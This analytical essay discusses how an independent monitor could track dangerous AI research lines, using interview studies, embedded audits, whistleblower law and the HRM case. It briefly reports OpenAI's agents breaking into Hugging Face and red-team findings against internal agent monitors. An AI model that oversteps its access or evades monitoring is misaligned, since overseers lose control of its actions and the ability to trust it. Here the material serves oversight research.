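Neither group is obviously more reliable. Company researchers have seen results that academics haven't, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier developer, and a company that needs investors has reason to sound close to a breakthrough. The evidence so far favors the company researchers, since AI does now seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic, although a doubling of pace is much less than an intelligence explosion. A monitor with contacts only in universities would probably have reacted too slowly, though it would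 have heard more reasons why the research might stall than one with contacts only in companies.

None of the 14 core questions asked participants to describe unpublished work at their employers. This probably made it easier for them to take part, but it also meant that the interviews gathered opinions about an already famous line of research and were unlikely to uncover a new one. Participants did suggest useful warning signs. One proposed watching for an AI system that trains a small language model almost unaided, and another for companies that use their most advanced systems only internally.

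### The 157 who did not take part

Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, about 14%, agreed to an interview. Twenty of them ranked research automation among the worst risks. The views of the other 157 are unknown, so the share of all those invited who hold this view could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 agree, to 97%, if they all do.

Those are the extremes, but a fairly ordinary bias could produce the same result. If a share *p* of invited researchers hold a view, and they are *r* times as likely as the others to accept an interview, the share among those interviewed will be

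*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

With *r* = 4, an even split among those invited would produce the 80% that the study found among those interviewed. With *r* = 2, the true share among those invited would be about 67%. A researcher who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to spend an hour discussing it, so some bias in this direction seems likely. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the most worried company employees are the most cautious about talking to outsiders.

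The recruitment methods probably add to the bias. People who write papers about intelligence explosions tend to find them important. The professional contacts came partly from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, whose members often share the same worries. Asking each participant to suggest someone who disagreed was a good idea, but participants may have named friends who differed only about dates. Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random and don't claim to have found a consensus. The first author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

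Field and colleagues still spoke to more people than either of the two earlier interview studies they cite, which had eight and five participants. AISI funded the larger one, by Epoch AI, according to its *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, so at least one government has considered a study that small worth funding.

A research monitor can tolerate an unrepresentative sample better than a pollster can. If one researcher describes a worrying result, the monitor has something to check, whatever the other 181 think. Refusals are a separate problem, because people on the most sensitive projects are probably the most likely to refuse. Returning to the same researchers every six months might be more useful than doubling their number, because if the same 25 became much more worried, the change couldn't be due to who had accepted the invitation.

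### Regular interviews by a government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an American agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies. It suggests either the AI Safety Institute, as the government's AI testing office was then called, or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Similar interviews already take place in nuclear security and aviation. The paper also proposes a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and resident inspectors at the companies.

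One of their scenarios shows the purpose of the interviews. A company's AI system has been speeding up its research by a factor of two to three, and early estimates suggest that the next system will speed it up tenfold. Most employees expect to solve safety problems as they arise. A few are very frightened, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of intelligence explosions but have other priorities.

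A hotline helps only if one of the frightened employees decides to call it. With regular interviews, nobody has to decide to become a whistleblower. If an agency talks to forty people every quarter, a manager can't tell from the calendar which of them raised a concern. An interviewer with this scenario in mind might ask:

- How much faster does your team work with its best internal model than it did six months ago, and how do you know?
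- Which results did a person check last year that nobody checks now?
- What result would make you want to stop the project?
- If you thought a safeguard had failed, whom would you tell, and could that person halt the work?
- Is anyone here working on an idea that would worry you if it succeeded?

GovAI also suggest asking technical staff whether they expect today's methods of aligning models to remain reliable for the next three, six and twelve months. The interviewer can later check who was right, and so learn whose judgement to trust.

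The employee gets a routine and fairly safe way to speak, and the company gets a chance to correct officials' misunderstandings before they turn into rules. But company lawyers may coach the staff, and GovAI note that employees sometimes withhold or alter what they tell reviewers. Officials also have to understand the answers. Foreign researchers whose visas depend on the same government may be especially careful, and any employee may wonder whether the government wants the information for safety or for military programmes. A private monitor would arouse less suspicion, but it couldn't compel anyone to talk.

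In practice the American government can't compel much either. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department test their models before release. According to The Next Web, the arrangement is voluntary, and the office that runs it has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff.

### Agreements to test models or share data

A written agreement can settle what outsiders may examine, how long they have and what they may publish. Developers also benefit from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of frontier AI companies, says that these assessments can confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and supplement a company's own expertise. OpenAI likewise argues that sustained relationships with outside testers help people stay ahead of new risks. A good result also gives the developer useful publicity.

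Testers often get too little time. The AI Security Institute had eight days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days to test Opus 4.6, according to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain.

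A more basic problem for a research monitor is that these agreements usually begin when a model is nearly finished. METR's questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report* is a better precedent. Four companies answered it in detail and let METR publish without their approval. A research monitor could send a similar questionnaire every six months, asking which broad areas of research had grown fastest and which the company had dropped. Even vague answers would be useful if several companies began to give the same ones.

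### Working inside the company

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, at Anthropic, and took part in two at OpenAI that summer. One of the OpenAI assessments examined how the company's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The other tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The Anthropic assessment also covered monitoring systems, and in both cases the outsiders found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. The terms of the three assessments varied a good deal.

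| Assessment | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent monitoring at Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Some of the monitoring systems | In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which leaves out some context without marking every omission |
| The Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, six days | Transcripts and answers from staff; no chance to question the model, no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact all non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
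| Agent monitoring at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One person each from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks | Code, internal documents and about a dozen staff | A 61-page internal report for OpenAI, then a public account in October |

Being inside a laboratory helps assessors mainly because they can check one kind of evidence against another. They can read the policy, ask the engineer who runs the system whether people follow it, and then test the system themselves. They can also ask for more when something looks odd. The team investigating the break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, partly to deal with gaps in what it had received.

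GovAI recommend that assessors stay continuously, rather than make short visits like these, and have the same access as employees who do similar work. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently based at the largest banks. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

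Developers have begun to accept outside review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised reviewers desks, company laptops and continuing access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised employee-like access. An assessment can save a company money if it prevents an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI said had delayed its research at great cost. Anthropic fixed one fault less than 24 hours after METR found it.

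The developer also takes on risks. Assessors may overhear trade secrets or find out that a public statement was untrue, and their records may end up in court. AI companies' lawyers presumably know that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

GovAI's proposals for protecting trade secrets would make an embedded assessor a poor research monitor. GovAI suggests limiting assessors' access to the agreed subject, supervising them and keeping them physically away from unrelated operations. These limits are sensible for testing a security control, but a line of research unknown to outsiders would count as an unrelated operation, so the assessor would be kept away from it. GovAI also lists as a risk to a developer's secrets that staff may informally tell assessors about worries they have never raised with management, but for a research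 monitor these conversations would be the main benefit of access.

GovAI wants later assessments to cover more ground and identify "unknown unknowns". As a modest step, assessors could ask research managers every quarter which research directions had received much more computing power, without asking how the methods worked. A developer could probably accept this, and the monitor could then ask further questions about any sudden change.

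When publication is restricted, readers have to rely on the assessors' honesty. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. Readers also have to trust METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which the company heavily redacted. They can reasonably give weight to such conclusions because METR has a good record, but they can't check them. A new monitor without such a record would find it much harder to persuade anyone with a redacted report.

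### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), published on 2 October, cites reports that some sensitive information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said publicly that it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

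The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

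Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since a person can share material for good reasons and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a rule more readily against people who annoy it. But the effect on other employees is much the same either way. Anyone at OpenAI who gets a message from an outside organisation now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information, and one of them says he was doing what the company had asked.

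OpenAI didn't cut off METR. Rein and Kaufman's account of their three weeks at OpenAI came out on 22 October, less than two weeks after the company's statement. A company's relationship with an outside organisation can therefore survive a crisis in which employees lose their jobs. A monitor that cares about its contacts should ask for written permission specifying which staff may share what, and should be reluctant to accept anything beyond that, however useful.

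### What whistleblower laws cover

Employees also have some legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

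This protection would do little for most of a research monitor's contacts. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a nonprofit. It applies mainly to safety staff, while the person who first notices that a new training method works surprisingly well may be an ordinary researcher. And an idea that could become dangerous in two years is hardly a specific and substantial danger now, so much of the lead time may be gone before a worry meets the legal standard.

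Federal trade-secrets law has a similar gap. It protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but most dangerous research would be legal.

Contracts can help or hinder disclosure. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after press reports. GovAI recommends that agreements for embedded assessments preserve the assessors' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by the developer and by their own organisation. A research monitor could ask for the same terms. It could also help worried employees by explaining the official channels and paying for independent legal advice, even when it couldn't safely receive the confidential information itself.

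### Money, careers and goodwill

Almost all the access described so far is voluntary. A developer can decide whom to invite and when, and GovAI point out that it may prefer to arrange one-off assessments when it expects good results. It can also pay external evaluators for their time, as Google DeepMind does, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside testing but didn't name the testers.

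Developers can legitimately pay a monitoring organisation for its time, as companies pay their financial auditors. But the organisation might soften a report to get the next contract, or an analyst might do so to get a job. Developers pay very well, and they want to hire the same people a good research monitor would employ. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. GovAI suggests similar waiting periods for AI assessors, along with rotating staff and disclosing conflicts of interest. It opposes excluding everyone who has had links with a developer, because too few qualified people would remain.

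Capture would be harder to detect in a research monitor than in an auditor. An auditor has a fixed subject and has to publish something about it. A monitor chooses what to look into, so it could avoid a subject that might upset a valuable contact, and nobody outside would notice. It could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the subjects it had considered and the companies that had declined to answer, and by working with enough developers that it could continue if any one of them refused to cooperate. Its funding should come from sources other than developers, though even philanthropy isn't automatically independent, since some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies.

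### Few contacts in China

The embedded assessments so far have taken place at American companies, and the interviews were nearly as concentrated on the United States. Field and colleagues counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. They call their international findings speculative, and most of their evidence about China comes from one professor, who said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Even if the professor was right, researchers who don't believe in an intelligence explosion could still invent a method that contributes to one.

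Chinese developers' papers and open models make up for some of this, as long as they keep publishing. Wasil and colleagues also recommend unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety series has already met in Beijing. Such meetings help people get to know each other, but senior scientists at a formal dialogue are unlikely to reveal what a laboratory has tried recently. A monitor would probably learn more by employing people who read Chinese and go to the same technical conferences as younger researchers.

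A monitoring organisation would have to be careful with its contacts. An American employee who talks too freely may lose a job, but a Chinese researcher who seemed to be reporting to a Western organisation could be in much worse trouble. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A partner organisation in China, with its own staff and relationship with the authorities, might be safer than a foreign monitor's private network, but it would be less free to share what it learned.

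### Should a monitor do research of its own?

The participant who proposed a monitor around 2017 ruled out a research institute for the role because of conflicts of interest. This makes practical sense, because researchers won't describe an unpublished idea to someone who might use it, and a developer's lawyers would be suspicious if a visitor's organisation later published something similar. A monitor that favours one approach to safety might also judge rival approaches too harshly or miss the dangers of its own.

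On the other hand, people who stop doing research soon fall behind, because the field moves fast. Researchers like talking to peers, and they get bored with interviewers who need everything explained. METR and Redwood Research both do research, and OpenAI still gave them access to its code, which suggests that developers don't object to outsiders just for being researchers. METR mostly measures what AI systems can do, which doesn't compete with the work of the people it visits.

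A complete ban would therefore be a mistake. A research monitor should not try to invent better architectures or training methods, and it probably shouldn't raise money for a safety agenda of its own. But it needs people who can reproduce a published result on a small scale and tell whether a surprising claim is true. It could borrow working researchers for a year or two, with a waiting period before they could join a competitor of any company whose secrets they had seen. That would make recruitment harder, because a year is a long time to be away from frontier research, and the best candidates would lose the most by leaving it.

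## Can the danger of a research line be judged before it succeeds?

After reading the papers and talking to the researchers, a monitor must still judge whether a research line will work, what people could do with it if it did, and whether it would add more to the danger from AI than to safety.

Two experts can give a research line the same overall risk for very different reasons. Suppose one thinks a new training method has a 10% chance of working and, if it works, a 20% chance of letting small groups build very dangerous systems. The other thinks it has only a 2% chance of working, but would certainly let small groups build such systems if it did. Both put the risk at 2%, but the first should find out more about the method's uses, while the second should test whether it works. Someone monitoring the research who recorded only the 2% could not tell which kind of evidence to look for.

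### Does the work help safety more than it helps AI in general?

Almost any progress in AI can pass for safety research, because a more capable system also makes fewer mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) therefore argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a safety paper should improve safety more than general capabilities. A technique that makes a model more reliable only by making it better at everything doesn't improve safety relative to capabilities.

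An appendix to the paper contains "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires that researchers can fill in about their own safety papers. Researchers explain how their work would reduce existential risk (risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential), why it would help safety more than general capabilities, and one way it might bring dangers closer. They also say whether it advances tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues, or general aims such as efficiency, planning and recursive self-improvement.

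The sheets don't produce a score. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an equation, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but they say the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. They also warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have several contributing causes, including competitive pressure and a poor safety culture. A monitor could apply the same point to dangerous research, since a harmless-looking method might raise the risk of catastrophe by making companies compete harder.

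A few people have used the sheets. A 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered prizes for analyses of existential risk. Some later papers by Hendrycks, Mazeika and their collaborators included completed sheets, among them a 2023 paper on reading and controlling the internal states of language models. Few others seem to have used them, and nobody seems to have later checked whether the answers were right.

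The bigger difficulty for a research monitor is that the sheets rely on willing authors. Safety researchers have reason to think about the balance and to describe it favourably. A monitor would have to answer the same questions about other people's research, often without their help, and most of that research doesn't claim to be about safety. The question of how the work might bring dangers closer is probably the most useful to keep, because an enthusiast has to describe a bad outcome to answer it.

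### Scoring tools that already exist

In 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that scored AI-enabled biological tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict the properties of a virus. The analysts rated how much each tool's abilities could help someone misuse biology, and considered how mature and accessible the tool was. They assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the top category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

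The index has two features worth copying. It applies the same written criteria to every tool, so a critic can dispute one rating without rejecting the whole list. It also separates what a tool can do from who can get it, so a government can see whether to focus on the technology or its release.

But the analysts had an easier job than a research monitor would. They didn't have to guess whether the tools would work, and they could compare each tool with the steps needed to make a biological weapon, which decades of biosecurity research had identified. No such list exists for a new way of training neural networks, because the same method might be used in a chess program or an automated scientist. The assessment also came too late to affect the release of the eight open tools, whereas a monitor would have to judge earlier, with much worse evidence.

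### AI research automation, where success is partial

AI research automation ought to be one of the easier lines to judge, because it already works to some extent. People still disagree about how far it has progressed and whether it will speed up safety research as much as everything else.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They suggest following several imperfect measures at once and updating them often, since annual assessments could be too slow. They give two examples of events that should make planners stop assuming that advanced AI is a long way off.

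OpenAI has since published some of the relevant data. Its *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how the company's researchers use AI agents and what they get from them.

| What RAND's researchers would track | What OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Length of task that agents can finish alone | Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March |
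| Scores on privately held tests | An internal capability index |
| Researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them | Researchers' perspectives on using AI |
| Trigger: agents complete software projects lasting several weeks | Success rates for much shorter tasks |
| Trigger: AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Spending on agents compared with pay, code changed, experiments run |

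The match is closer than one might expect from a voluntary disclosure. OpenAI also gave some detail that would be lost in an average. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

The 46% figure behind the headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give them. It is close to RAND's 50% trigger but measures something different, because it leaves out the tasks researchers kept for themselves, presumably the ones they expected agents to fail at. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, agents could succeed every time and still automate only a tenth of the research.

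Another OpenAI figure gives the opposite impression. In September the company said that its agents did three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Taken literally, this means that agents were doing 75% of the work and OpenAI had already passed the trigger. But a day's work by an agent may be less valuable than a day's work by a person, and more of it may be wasted. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from 6 September with the same main title, OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up.

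So the same figures can put a company on either side of the line, depending on what "substantially automates" means. A monitor should settle the definition before it sees the figures. It could, for example, ask a random sample of researchers to list everything their team did last week and mark which items a person had done, checked or only approved. Sarma and colleagues think that developers are best placed to collect such data, and that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also expect developers to be reluctant to go first, because of competition and possible regulation.

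OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could help safety by also doing alignment research and building defences. This is plausible, but capabilities and safety research may not speed up equally. Training an agent is easiest when a computer can check its answers. A researcher trying to raise a model's test scores gets a clear result every time, but much safety research concerns the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. According to Kahn, OpenAI's own chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, so even full access to the company's internal figures doesn't settle whether this line of research does more good than harm.

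### A small model that caused a large alarm

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was a much harder case. Sapient, a small laboratory in Singapore, released it in June 2025. HRM had 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Yet Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other. Posts about the model on X got more than 4 million views.

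HRM has two connected modules. The fast one updates its internal state several times, then the slow one updates once, and the cycle repeats. In an outer loop, the model produces an answer, then either stops or tries to improve it. Sapient's researchers compared the two speeds to slow planning and fast execution in the brain.

A contributor to an online AI safety forum thought HRM was the most promising of several new approaches that learn efficiently from little data. He argued that the human brain shows such learning is possible, and that safety researchers were paying too much attention to large language models. He estimated a roughly 75% chance that by 1 February 2026 this line of research would produce a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 with at most a tenth of its parameters.

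Most readers disagreed. One put the chance at 10%, another reader's prediction market stood at 9–12%, and a third gave a new architecture about a 1% chance of overtaking transformers within two years. Readers pointed out that being good at one kind of puzzle is weak evidence of general ability. One reasoned that Sapient's researchers probably wouldn't have published the paper if they had seen a way to reach GPT-4's level in six months.

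### What the tests found

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, soon tested HRM on a hidden set. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it reported scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the 32% impressive for such a small model and did not regard the 2% as meaningful progress. Its analysts then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered:

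- When they replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points.
- Letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points. Going from no revisions to the equivalent of eight passes doubled it.
- Sapient had trained HRM on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would be tested on. Training on the examples from those 400 alone still produced a score of 31%, compared with the original 41%.

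HRM also needed a label for each puzzle, and it had to have seen that label in training, so solving a new puzzle meant training it again. This was allowed because the model never saw the test answers, but it fell well short of the flexible learning that had caused the alarm.

Later studies mostly supported ARC Prize's conclusions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with other networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Networks that repeatedly refined their answer did much better than those that didn't, but a simple transformer run 16 times slightly outperformed HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor to HRM, solved no puzzles when the correct label was replaced by a blank or random one. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), a network without recursion was competitive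 on ARC-AGI-1, and the best system in the comparison solved under 12% of ARC-AGI-2.

The two official runs cost $148.50 and $201 in computing. Even with a few weeks of an expert's salary for the rest of the analysis, this is very cheap for dealing with an alarm that had reached millions of people. It was possible because Sapient had published its code. A monitor could do the same for any open research line, and should probably have a small budget for it.

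### The line continued anyway

The forecast was wrong, but HRM did lead to further research. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with just 7 million parameters, and that the paper describing it won first place in the 2025 paper awards. Other researchers began to build similar loops into small language models, for example in *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026).

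In May 2026, more than three months after the forecast's deadline, Sapient released a language model. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch in 46 hours on 16 GPUs for about $1,472. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Open models with two to seven times as many parameters, which used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much computing power, had similar scores. GPT-4 had scored about 86% on the same exam in 2023. Sapient's model is also a raw checkpoint with no training as a chat assistant, according to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*.

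Wang and colleagues also measured where the improvement came from. An ordinary transformer with conventional training scored 40.6% on MMLU. When they trained it only to produce answers and let it read each question as a whole, it scored 53.2%. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised the score to 60.7%. The training method therefore contributed about 12.6 points and the new architecture about 7.5. The comparison with other models is somewhat generous to HRM, because larger language models wrote part of the training data and the estimate of computing power leaves out what those models used.

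In August 2025, a probability of 75% was much too high, and ARC Prize's results were a good reason to lower it. The forecaster did so, although he still thought the wider line of research could produce something unexpected. But a monitor that stopped following the research would have missed a modest but real gain in efficiency. It would have done better to write down what would change its mind: success with language, success on problems the model had not trained on, and an advantage that persists as the models get bigger. HRM-Text has since succeeded with language, but its largest version has 1 billion parameters, so nobody outside Sapient can say much about the effect of size.

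The argument over GPT-4 also distracted people from a danger that doesn't depend on HRM being especially powerful. Today's reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps, which people can check for signs of trouble. HRM reasons in internal numbers instead. Rodrigues and Kang point out that this feature, which makes such models attractive, also removes the most accessible record of how they reach an answer. They trained simple detectors that could read facts about a puzzle from HRM's internal states with about 90% accuracy. But erasing the directions the detectors relied on changed HRM's performance no more than erasing random ones, so the detectors hadn't found what the model was using. If a method like this became standard, supervisors could lose one of their best tools even if the systems were no more capable than before. That risk counts against the research line more clearly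 than any puzzle score does.

### How well did experts foresee the last year?

In October 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, which maps the obstacles to AI that could automate most cognitive work. It draws on interviews with experts, a literature review and a workshop to identify eight indicators of progress. A research monitor would produce something close to this, and a year is long enough to see how it has held up.

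AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports that most of the experts interviewed considered a lack of original insight a major shortcoming of AI systems, and that attempts to automate scientific papers had mostly recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. OpenAI's *Milestone* page records that seven months later an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old problem about how often a given distance can occur among points on a plane. Mathematicians can check proofs, so this result doesn't show that AI has good ideas in fields where ideas are harder to check, but anyone reassured by AI's lack of original insight had reason to reconsider in less than a year.

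Adaptability has improved almost as fast. Some of the experts thought that AGI would need continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. ARC-AGI-3 tests a related ability by putting AI systems in unfamiliar games with no instructions. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. It did this by managing its memory better, which the institute had listed as one possible route to adaptability, without needing to keep changing its weights.

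The evidence on long tasks is mixed. The institute reported that people still did better than AI on tasks longer than a few hours, and that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. By September 2026 OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, which would be faster than the trend. But agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that they are still unreliable at ordinary research, even when they can do much longer tasks under favourable conditions.

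The map was a good list of things to watch, but much less useful as a guide to how long each obstacle would last, which was mostly not its purpose. The institute gave few dates or probabilities, so nobody can tell how well calibrated its experts were. It also said that it had chosen mainly people who believed scaling up language models would be enough to reach AGI. They were well placed to notice progress in language models, but less likely to identify a dangerous alternative such as the brain-like learning that Byrnes worries about. A monitor could improve on this exercise fairly easily by asking for a probability and a date for each obstacle and including some people who expect the scaling approach to fail.

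### Do expert judges agree with each other?

The institute's map also listed tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging research ideas, and progress on these has been much slower. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers and a member of the company's fellowship programme tested how well AI models judge research ideas. The findings about human judges are at least as interesting as those about the models.

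Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and had four of them score each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed with colleagues about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after a discussion by researchers who reported strong confidence. For the final test, they kept confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that experienced researchers would match the test's answers 77% of the time.

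The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, that is only about two standard errors better than guessing, and the other models were close to chance. For now, a monitor can't rely on a model for the final judgement, but it could use one to find and summarise papers.

The 77% figure measures agreement among human experts rather than their accuracy, because each "correct" answer is the preference of one confident researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so all ten researchers could share the same mistake. The figure also applies to relatively easy pairs. After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 comparisons (about 18%) between proposals written for the same prompt.

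The researchers also worked quickly. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, and experts who had a week would probably agree more. But a monitor that follows hundreds of research lines will also have to make many first judgements in ten minutes. Judging danger may well be harder than judging quality, because the monitor has to imagine what other people would do with a result.

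### Four real dangers among 104 alarms

Even a good judge will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous research lines are rare. Suppose a monitor follows 1,000 lines, of which five are dangerous. If its judge flags 80% of the dangerous lines and 10% of the others, four flags will be correct and about 100 will be false alarms.

- Real alarms: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- False alarms: 0.1 × 995 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 4 / 104 ≈ 4%

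The numbers are invented, but this judge is probably better than anyone available, given how often the researchers in *TASTE* disagreed. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many lines are dangerous. If 50 of the 1,000 lines were dangerous, the same judge would raise 135 alarms, of which 40, or about 30%, would be real. Nobody knows how many lines are actually dangerous, and experts who disagree about that will disagree about nearly every alarm.

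The usual remedy is for a second judge to review the research lines that the first one flagged. This helps less if the second judge makes the same mistakes.

| Procedure | Lines needing a second review | Final alarms | Real dangers among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge only | 0 | 104 | 4 | 4% |
| Second judge equally good and fully independent | 104 | 13 | 3.2 | 24% |
| Second judge repeats half of the false alarms | 104 | 58 | 3.2 | 6% |
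| Looser first judge, stricter second judge | 303 | 19 | 4.3 | 22% |

An independent second judge cuts the monitor's alarms to 13, about three of them real. A small staff could investigate all 13 properly. But suppose half the first judge's false alarms come from something that would fool anyone, such as an exciting paper with a misleading test score. The second judge would repeat those and reject 90% of the rest, leaving 58 alarms, hardly any of them real.

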